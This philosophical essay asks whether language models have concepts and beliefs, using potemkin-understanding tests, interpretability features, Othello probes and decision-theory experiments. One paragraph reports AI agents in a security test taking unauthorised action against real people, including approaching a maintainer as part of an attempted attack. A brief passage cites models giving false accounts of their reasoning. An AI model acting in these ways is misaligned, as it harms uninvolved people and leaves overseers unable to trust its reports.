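Engineers first train a language model to predict text. They cut a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and, after "the cat sat on the", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make "mat" slightly more likely. If the probability rose to 0.25, the penalty would fall to about 1.39.

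A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and almost none of them has ever occurred, so a program could not model language well just by counting which words follow which. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) explains that a neural network instead represents each word by a long list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so what the network learns about one carries over to others. The network also adjusts the numbers to the context, so "play" gets a different list in "the children play" than in "theatrical play".

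Developers then train the model further. They use people's judgements of its answers to make good answers more likely, and they reward it for solving mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

A model trained only on text is the reverse of the parrot. It can infer that scarlet things are red and that nothing is both red and green all over, but it has never encountered anything red. It resembles someone who knows what follows from a thing's being "grivey" but has no wand to detect which things are grivey. Many current models also accept pictures, which gives them some connection to the things they describe. But the models that miscounted the legs of altered animals show that a familiar answer can override what is in the picture.

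Language models also miss some links between words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They could do so when both facts were in their prompt. So they could make the inference, but not always from what they had learned in training.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

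If a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can be fairly confident that the student will recognise one, even though the definition is only one of countless things a person might get right or wrong about haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confidence is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, each with predictable effects. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give the wrong definition and also write haikus with the wrong middle line.

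They call a set of questions a *keystone* if nobody with a human misunderstanding could answer all of them correctly. More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept gives each possible example or definition a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

any human *f* that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\*

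The octopus trainer faces the same problem, since many rules fit any short list of answers. A few questions are enough to test people because people hardly ever follow the odd rules. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it can agree with *f*\* on the whole keystone and still give wrong answers elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages of empty façades that Potemkin supposedly built.

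They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to define a concept, then say whether examples fitted it, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit. Some of the poems were recent competition entries. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled online forum posts for the psychological biases.

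The potemkin rate is the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time, the experimenters doubled the rate so that 1 means no better than guessing. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they had high potemkin rates:

| Model | Classifying examples | Producing examples | Editing |
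|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Because the reported rate is double the share of wrong answers, the overall rate of 0.55 for classifying means that the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which is still high given that they had just defined the concepts correctly. In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

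The experiment's main weakness is that nobody gave the same questions to people. Potemkins are by definition mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that do look inhuman, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a forum post commits it. Rhyme is also a special case, because a model that receives only text has never heard a word. Its trouble with rhymes may come from its weak connection to things outside text, but its mistakes in game theory can't.

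The experimenters also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition before they tested a model further. This helped only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

### Does a model agree with itself?

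A model that misapplies a word might be consistently applying a slightly different concept, like a child who uses "cow" for bulls too. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example. On a scale where 0 means the model's two responses always agreed and 1 means they agreed no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. These models had no stable concept that would explain their errors. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, scored 0.04 even though it had often misapplied the same concepts, so it may well have been applying concepts slightly different from ours.

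In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. In one example, Claude considered two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. Across all the models, the rate of such failures was 0.62, where 1 again means chance. The experimenters call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, but it is hard to interpret it that way because they also had the models write slightly incorrect answers and then grade them, and someone who fully understands a concept can miss a slight error. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test but 0.03 on the simpler test of agreement.

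Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the idea to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test a model produced something to a specification and then judged whether it met the specification. They corrected the scores for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model agrees with itself 95% of the time on a yes-or-no test, the corrected score is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the reverse of the earlier scale.

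| What the model produced and then judged or solved | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example of the concept | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Something that is not an example | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| A list of examples | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| A question changed so that "none of the above" is right | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

These models usually reaffirmed a single example, so they did much better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had on the similar test in 2025. The result in the last row may be less serious than it looks, because a model could fail that test by mistakenly leaving a correct option in the question and then correctly choosing it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that some of the agreement may come from a general tendency to answer yes.

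They then compared self-agreement with 440 measurements of how often a model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had identified. Models that agreed with themselves more tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after the experimenters adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. The comparison rests on differences among only ten models, and within a single model, self-agreement did not predict which concepts it would get wrong. Still, consistency is different from being right, since a doctor with a firm misconception about when a headache is an emergency will give bad advice and approve of it on rereading.

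The most advanced models in these two experiments date from 2025, and more recent results come mostly from smaller models. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), models had to work out a rule, such as one about which object is above another, and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one case right in 93.21% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17%. It was right in roughly 63% of cases overall, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right in only about 1% of tasks. It had apparently learned some rules completely and others only in part. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models had trouble even with definitions. They could tell when someone used a term in the wrong context, but they sometimes rejected correct definitions and overlooked missing parts.

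### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026 language models also solved a large number of open problems in mathematics, which seems impossible for anyone who can only recite definitions. One was the local smoothing conjecture of 1991, about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

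OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that such formal proofs break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. The check doesn't depend on expertise or persuasion, so a proof can't pass just because it sounds like a mathematician wrote it.

A correct definition suggests that a model can use a concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues showed that this evidence can be misleading. A proof is a different kind of evidence because writing one requires using the concepts in it. If a model defined a term correctly on the first page and misapplied it on the tenth, the proof would normally fail. Long proofs would also rarely succeed at the error rates in the potemkin experiment. If a model gets each step of a 200-step proof right 99% of the time, it will get all 200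 right only about 13% of the time. A model can do better by finding and repairing its own errors, but that also requires seeing which steps follow from others.

Proving new theorems about a mathematical concept is about the best possible evidence of having mastered its inferential links. So the inferential account gives strong reason to credit these models with many mathematical concepts, at least as far as inference goes.

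The models found these proofs before the Lean versions were written, so the checker does not explain their success as it would for a program that tried steps at random and kept whatever Lean accepted. Such a program might eventually prove something without grasping anything. The local smoothing proof existed on 18 October, and its Lean version came a day later. Similarly, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) describes a model that found arguments for ten open problems and only afterwards put them into Lean. Finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens, far too little for blind search.

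Another objection is that we hear mainly about the successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released a collection of results on 372 of them. This 9% success rate is not a serious problem, because a model can't produce a long proof by luck, as an animal can choose the right one of two boxes, and because mathematicians who fail to solve most famous problems still understand them. Leech and colleagues also note that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most were general arguments, which are harder to find by trying cases.

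A better objection is that Brandom also requires a thinker to answer for its claims when others ask for reasons. By 10 October three of the 372 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, and OpenAI answered for them. The model had given reasons but had nothing at stake. It also didn't always give them as a colleague would. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a mathematically trained reader of one of the ten August results complains that the write-up dwells on routine preparation and introduces the crucial idea "without any fuss or fanfare", and that the Lean proof gave them no understanding. Picking out the step that matters is part of giving reasons to someone else, and a checker can't test for it. But a poor explanation doesn't show that the model failed to understand, since many good mathematicians write badly.

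Mathematics is also where a model's weak connection to the things its words refer to matters least. Nobody learns what a prime number is by seeing one, and most of what there is to know about primes is how they relate to other numbers. By contrast, a model could make every correct inference about wet things and still be unable to tell whether a particular ball is wet. A version of this problem remains even in mathematics, because Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from the formal definitions. As Leech and colleagues point out, someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

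The proofs do not refute the potemkin results either. OpenAI used much more recent models for the proofs, and a model that can prove results about waves in every dimension might still misjudge a slant rhyme. Such uneven abilities would be very strange in a person, but there was never a strong reason to expect a model to have the same combinations of abilities as people.

### Finding and amplifying features

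A model's behaviour does not establish what happens inside it between the question and the answer. Researchers can examine this directly because they have access to every number in the network. But a single unit usually helps represent many unrelated subjects, so they look for *features*, which are directions in the activity of many units together.

Suppose a layer had only two units, with activities of 3 and 4. We could report those two numbers, or say that the layer's activity has strength 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The second description is more informative if that direction is active whenever the text is about bridges. Real layers have thousands of units and many more useful directions than units.

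Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of a layer as a sum of directions:

activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant starting point. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activity badly and for using too much total feature strength, which pushes it towards representing each piece of text with only a few features. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active for a typical token. The researchers then worked out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

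In 2024, Anthropic reported a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other monuments, similar bridges and nearby attractions. The feature responded in several languages and to photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The features closest to it included ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

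Templeton and colleagues then changed the feature's strength. In the example with two units, raising the strength from 5 to 50 would change the activities from 3 and 4 to 30 and 40. The model normally answered questions about its physical form by saying that it had none. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, as well as being active when the bridge comes up.

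### Which marks of a concept a feature has

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that such features do enough of what concepts do to count as a basic form of conceptual understanding. The first reason is that a feature unifies different ways of referring to the same thing. People refer to the bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark or as the orange bridge in SF, and a model that connects all of these to one feature can use what it has learned from each. This is close to Millikan's idea that having a concept of something means being able to re-identify it. The feature is also specific to this bridge, since a feature for bridges in general would respond just as strongly to the Brooklyn Bridge.

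Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation with the bridge is not enough. Any network that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with the bridge, because the bridge affects what people write. They therefore also require that the feature help to cause the model's behaviour and help to explain its success. Amplifying the feature provides evidence that it helps to cause behaviour. To show that it helps to explain success, they argue that training produces features because they improve predictions. A model that distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge can better predict text about either, and it would never learn the distinction if doing so never improved a prediction.

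A concept must also allow for incorrect use. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the use right or wrong, which people routinely do with models. Others, including Millikan, think a state must have the function of representing something. Beckmann and Queloz follow Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives a model's states such functions by selecting them for their effects. If a feature has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge and activates for another bridge, the model has made an error, whatever anyone thinks of its answer.

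Finally, features are connected to each other. When a "cat" feature is active, parts of the network activate features for being a mammal and being furry. They can also suppress features, as when a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge reduces the activity of a feature for Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with the traditional view that nobody grasps "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". We would hope to find such connections inside a model if the inferences in its answers came from more than familiar strings of words.

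Looking inside a system can sometimes also show which of several rules it follows. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, so that going past 113 brought it back round the circle, as going past twelve does on a clock. They could switch off this mechanism and measure how well the memorised answers did alone. Nobody could do this with Herrnstein's pigeons, so the argument about whether they used memory or rules had to rely on how they pecked.

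### Whether a feature is more than a detector

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say that researchers have found a very good detector inside the model. It detects the bridge in Greek and in photographs, but Davidson never denied that discrimination could be as fine as we like. Most of the marks that Beckmann and Queloz list also apply, more or less, to the sensor in a smoke alarm:

| Mark | Golden Gate Bridge feature | Smoke alarm's sensor |
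|---|---|---|
| Responds to one thing in varied forms | names, descriptions and pictures of the bridge | smoke from wood, paper or oil |
| Causes what the system does | amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge | triggering it sounds the alarm |
| Has a function it can fail to perform | from training | from its designers |
| Activates or suppresses other states according to their content | location, history, nearby places | nothing comparable |

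Only the last row clearly separates them, so the case for calling a feature a concept depends mostly on its connections. A sceptic can object that one number raising or lowering another is not the same as taking one claim to support or exclude another. That is true of any single connection in the model, as it is of any single connection between nerve cells. If thousands of such connections together let a model draw the right conclusions in new cases, it is not clear what else an inferentialist could require inside the model. Someone who agrees with Davidson could still require the model to recognise an error, which nothing in the table does.

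It is also unclear whether the bridge feature's function is to track the bridge or to track how people write about it. Training selected the feature for predicting text, and people write falsehoods and fiction as well as facts. If a novel moves the bridge to Los Angeles, training rewards the model for predicting "Los Angeles". The bridge and what people write about it usually match, just as cats and the faint patterns in their pictures usually occur together, and training alone doesn't obviously settle which of them the feature tracks. If it only tracks writing, the amplified model made a bad prediction when it claimed to be a bridge, not a mistake about a bridge.

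There are also practical doubts. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret, and 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that just under half of the features seemed interpretable when Claude interpreted them. It recommends the neutral word "feature" because only some may correspond to concepts. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that an autoencoder can split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents. Amplifying a feature guards against this to some extent, but holding it at ten times its maximum puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

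Beckmann and Queloz think that models combine mechanisms like these with memorised text and rough shortcuts, often for the same task. A network trained on the board game Othello, for example, kept track of the board for most of the game but seemed to rely less on this record in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler methods were then good enough. Something similar could explain the potemkins. A model might define a haiku using passages that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, but judge a new poem by a much cruder method that never uses the definition. There would then be no single answer to whether the model has the concept of a haiku, because the part that defines the word and the part that applies it would barely be connected.

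## Whether language models have beliefs

A system could apply many concepts correctly and still believe nothing it writes. Davidson considered such a case in a 1990 essay on Alan Turing, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He thought that someone could in principle build a machine that thinks, and that its material did not matter. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still regard his friend as a person. But he argued that typed answers alone could never show that a machine thinks.

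### Turing's test with the machine in view

Turing proposed his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 people would be able to build a computer with at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Davidson thought the prediction was probably right but was more interested in what the test could show about thought. He simplified it so that the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

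Davidson agreed with Turing that we can find out whether something thinks only by having a person try to interpret it, but he objected that Turing's interrogator sees too little. If an object answers every question in good English, somebody's knowledge of English and the world must have produced the answers, but it could be the programmer's. To find out whether the object itself means anything by "dog", the interrogator has to see how its use of the word depends on dogs. Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to be able to see the machine, and both of them to be able to respond to the same things, as in his triangulation scene.

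Even that would not settle the matter. Someone could program a computer with sensors to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is nearby. When a person says this, we can assume they learned the word through experience of dogs. The computer may never have encountered a dog before, and in that case Davidson saw no reason to think it means anything by the words. He held that thought requires a history of learning from contact with things in the world, although he admitted he was unclear about exactly what kind of history.

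Davidson also held that having one belief requires having a great many others. An airline's computer may report that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. Davidson denied that it knows this, because it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. To want to win, a chess program would need a general idea of winning and other desires that could compete with that one. Until a machine has much of the basic information that people have, he wrote, we can say that information is represented in it but not that it has the information.

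### Shared files and pictures

Current language models do far better than the airline computer on this last requirement. They can answer questions about what a flight is, where Turin is and which day comes after Tuesday. It is less clear that they have competing desires.

Many language models also deal with things that their users can see. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model is usually one part of a larger product, which can treat the model's output as commands, carry them out and add the results to the next prompt. Suppose a user and a model are working on the same spreadsheet. The user raises the price of apples, and the model recalculates the total and warns that the order is now over budget. The user can see the change and the response, and can make another change to see what happens. This gives the user much of the evidence that Turing's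 interrogator lacked, at least about prices and totals.

The model's history is a harder problem. As Lin notes, its weights stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it picks up about the spreadsheet lasts only as long as the text of the conversation, unless the product stores it somewhere else. Its ability to use the word "apple" comes from training on people's writing and photographs. Davidson might compare this to the computer with the dog program, which relied on somebody else's experience of dogs. But the model learned to recognise apples from texts and pictures that exist partly because of apples, not from a rule that somebody wrote for it. Davidson also seems to have allowed that we can know a person through letters alone, so he did not require every connection to run through direct perception. I doubt he would have accepted training on text as a substitute for growing up among apples,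 but his essay does not rule it out.

The philosopher John-Michael Kuczynski thinks Davidson was wrong in any case to demand causal contact. In *Davidson on Turing* (2005), he accepts that a machine with no connection to Plato cannot think about Plato, but he denies that this shows the machine cannot think at all. He argues that a brain kept alive in a vat could still dream, understand what legs are for and do mathematics as well as anyone.

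The example of the brain in a vat is of limited help. If the brain came from a person, it has the history Davidson required, and if it came together by accident, it raises the same question as his duplicate made by lightning. Mathematics is a better example, because it is hard to see what causal contact with prime numbers would be. If a model can prove new theorems, that is at least some reason to doubt that having no contact with apples would leave it without any concepts. Davidson could still argue that nobody comes to understand proof without first talking with other people about ordinary things.

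### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Davidson thought an interpreter has to use some version of decision theory to work out how strongly a speaker believes various things. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did something similar with nine language models. They tested whether a single number, treated as a model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to many different questions about the same case.

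The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. Each of these three areas had 500 cases, with 16 questions about each case. One question called for a probability, two for a rougher judgement of it, and 13 for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

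For twelve of the decisions, the prompts expressed in three equivalent ways how likely the event had to be before the model should act. One prompt might set a threshold of 20%, another might say that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that won four points or lost one. A model that has a degree of belief and follows instructions should respond the same way to all three.

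For these decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), *z* is the inferred degree of belief and *τ* is the threshold in the instructions. α allows for a general tendency to act or hold back, and β measures how sharply the model's choices change as its belief crosses the threshold. Suppose α is 0 and the model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.3. With invented values of β, its chances of recommending a test are:

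| Threshold in the instructions | Sharp response (β = 4) | Weak response (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 74% |
| 10% | over 99% | 66% |
| 20% | 90% | 57% |
| 33% | 35% | 48% |

The most capable models were closer to the sharp pattern. The experimenters inferred the degree of belief from one type of answer and used it to predict the others. Their predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, much like the scale Herrnstein and colleagues used for pigeons. The predictions remained accurate when the experimenters fitted the formula to two areas and two wordings of the threshold, then tested it on the third area and third wording. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

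Weaker models were much less predictable. They also often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect of wording was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the experimenters examined for it.

These results count against the idea that a capable model's answers vary haphazardly with the wording of the question. They are weaker evidence of belief, because a hospital calculator that turns a patient's age and blood tests into a risk score, and recommends a further test if the score is above some threshold, would also fit the formula perfectly. The models are more impressive than the calculator because they can work from ordinary-language descriptions of kidneys, werewolves and experiments. That versatility is part of what Davidson asked for, but the formula does not measure it. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could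 agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

It is also unclear what would have the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same patient's case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two conversations with the same model can start from the same facts about a patient and still involve different degrees of belief.

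### When judgement and action come apart

A model's actions do not always make clear what it believed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test when some AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) later examined why the model had done this. In an earlier technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the people were real. The model's actions are consistent with its knowing this and going ahead anyway, or with its believing that the people were part of the test.

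What a model says can also fail to match what it does. In Smolin and Wilder's example, a model says an event is 60% likely but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such a mismatch would not show that the model had no belief about the event, since people who believe that smoking is harmful still smoke. Davidson explained such cases by supposing that a mind contains partly independent groups of beliefs and desires, though he thought we could recognise such behaviour as irrational only if most of the person's attitudes fitted together. A model's judgement and its refusal to bet could also come from states that never occurred together, because a separate question starts a separate conversation and what a model says about a case depends partly on the text already there.

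Models that reason step by step often write that an earlier step was wrong and then replace it, which looks like the surprise Davidson thought only a believer could have. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers cites experiments from 2023 in which models often gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did. GPT-4o also spoiled a rhyme and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme, which shows that a model can be able to detect an error and still not use that ability while writing.

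A model's behavior after it finds a mistake would be better evidence. Suppose a model adds up a column in a file, runs a program to check the total, and discovers that it had counted a year in the heading as a price. If it checks the heading of the next file before adding anything, the mistake has changed how it handles evidence. This comes close to meeting Allen's criteria for having a concept, which include learning to discriminate better as a result of detecting one's own mistakes. But the improvement may last only for one conversation, since the model's weights do not change. That would weaken the case that the model has learned from the mistake, as it would for an animal that forgot every correction by the next morning.

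### A network that keeps track of an Othello board

A model's behaviour does not settle whether anything inside it represents the situation it is writing about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a representation in a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, but the model received only a list of the squares, such as F4, where players had placed discs. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board.

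After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues showed that it had not simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

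They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. A linear probe just multiplies each activity by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small network that can do more elaborate calculations. The lowest error rates for any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
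| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. They then counted the errors in the network's predicted moves, judged by which moves were legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can hardly have learned suitable responses to those boards from its training games.

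The network sometimes undid these changes. In one example, the experimenters flipped a disc in the fifth layer, and the sixth layer restored it. They had to repeat the change in later layers to make it last, apparently because those layers could still draw on the original moves. This is a kind of error correction, but it does not suggest that the network represented the altered board as a mistake.

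### What a probe shows

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a doubt about the result with nonlinear probes. The moves of a game determine the whole board, so a powerful enough probe might have worked out the board itself from a record of the moves. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers the doubt. But a trained network might preserve the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without computing the board.

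A better answer came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board after all. It had to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also describes a simpler way of altering the board:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *x* is the network's activity, *p* is the probe's direction for, say, "mine", and α sets how far to move the activity in that direction. This addition changed the predicted moves in the same way as the earlier, more complicated procedure.

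The change from "black" to "mine" is relevant to Davidson's question about the dog and the bank president. On black's turn, the black disc on F4 and the mover's disc on F4 are the same disc, and the network's moves might never show which description suits the network better. Looking inside the network gave researchers a reason to prefer "mine". This shows that how a system represents something is not always as hidden as Davidson's examples suggest, though it does not show that the network has any idea of itself as a player.

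Later work has mostly supported the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves, at least until the last few moves of the game.

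For most networks, researchers have a probe's score but no successful alteration. A high score shows that information is available in the network's activity, but not that later parts of the network use it, as the miscounted legs of altered animals illustrate. The information may be a by-product, like a computer's heat, which reveals how hard the computer is working without affecting its calculations.

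A score can also reflect what anyone could have read from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two other figures. The floor is how well some simple part of the input predicts the answer, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on networks that estimated an effect by combining the results of several studies. When the kind of data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the range between them that the probe recovered was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it, so the network's representation was as good as before. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the Othello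 claim, and concluded that the input text largely explains some of them and that others hold up.

The evidence that a network uses what it represents is strongest for the Othello network, but it is an odd candidate for having beliefs, because it only predicts moves and did not learn to try to win. Davidson would say that the network represents the board but has no beliefs about it. The alterations make that view harder to defend than it was for the airline computer, because they show that the network's record of the board guides its predictions even for boards that did not appear in its training. But they do not show that the network has the desires or the many other beliefs that Davidson also required.

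### Chalmers on logging a machine's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes in a network, not only concepts. If a model's features for Australia and for heat are both active, we still don't know whether it represents that Australia is hot or that it isn't. Even if we knew which, the model might be treating it as true, trying to make it true or only supposing it for the sake of argument. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would continuously record a model's attitudes. For a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

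Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour, but the American philosopher David Lewis thought that an interpreter could use all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers adapts Lewis's idea to machines, where researchers can know nearly everything about the calculations but would still need a theory of which calculations amount to which attitudes. Most theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with), use (what the state goes on to do), or both. The Othello probes provide evidence of information, and the alterations provide evidence of use.

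Each of the current methods gives only part of such a log. Researchers found where the model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the stored location from Paris to Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not supply the name "Eiffel Tower" when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, so the change was not much like a new belief. Another group trained separate probes for names and countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country, so that they could read out, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Both methods require researchers to choose the facts in advance, and neither obviously extends to goals.

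Chalmers avoids part of the dispute about belief by introducing "generalized" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This approach is sensible for predicting what a machine will do next, but it does not answer Davidson's question of whether the machine has beliefs, since he never denied that a machine could contain and use information. A detailed log of these attitudes could still help, for example by showing whether a model that withdraws an answer also represents the earlier answer as false.

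### Words without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a language model's output has no meaning. If so, the sentence "I believe that this is a horse" is no evidence of belief when a model produces it. Their argument starts from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for a small flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks that is what she means. What she said still seems to be false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant.

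They extend the argument to every word, because any mark or sound could have meant something else. To use a word with its usual meaning, a speaker must somehow follow one set of conventions rather than another. What they call implicit attitudes are enough for this, without any conscious thought about conventions. An implicit belief is a set of internal states that correspond to things and vary with their properties, and an implicit intention is a connection from such states to behaviour.

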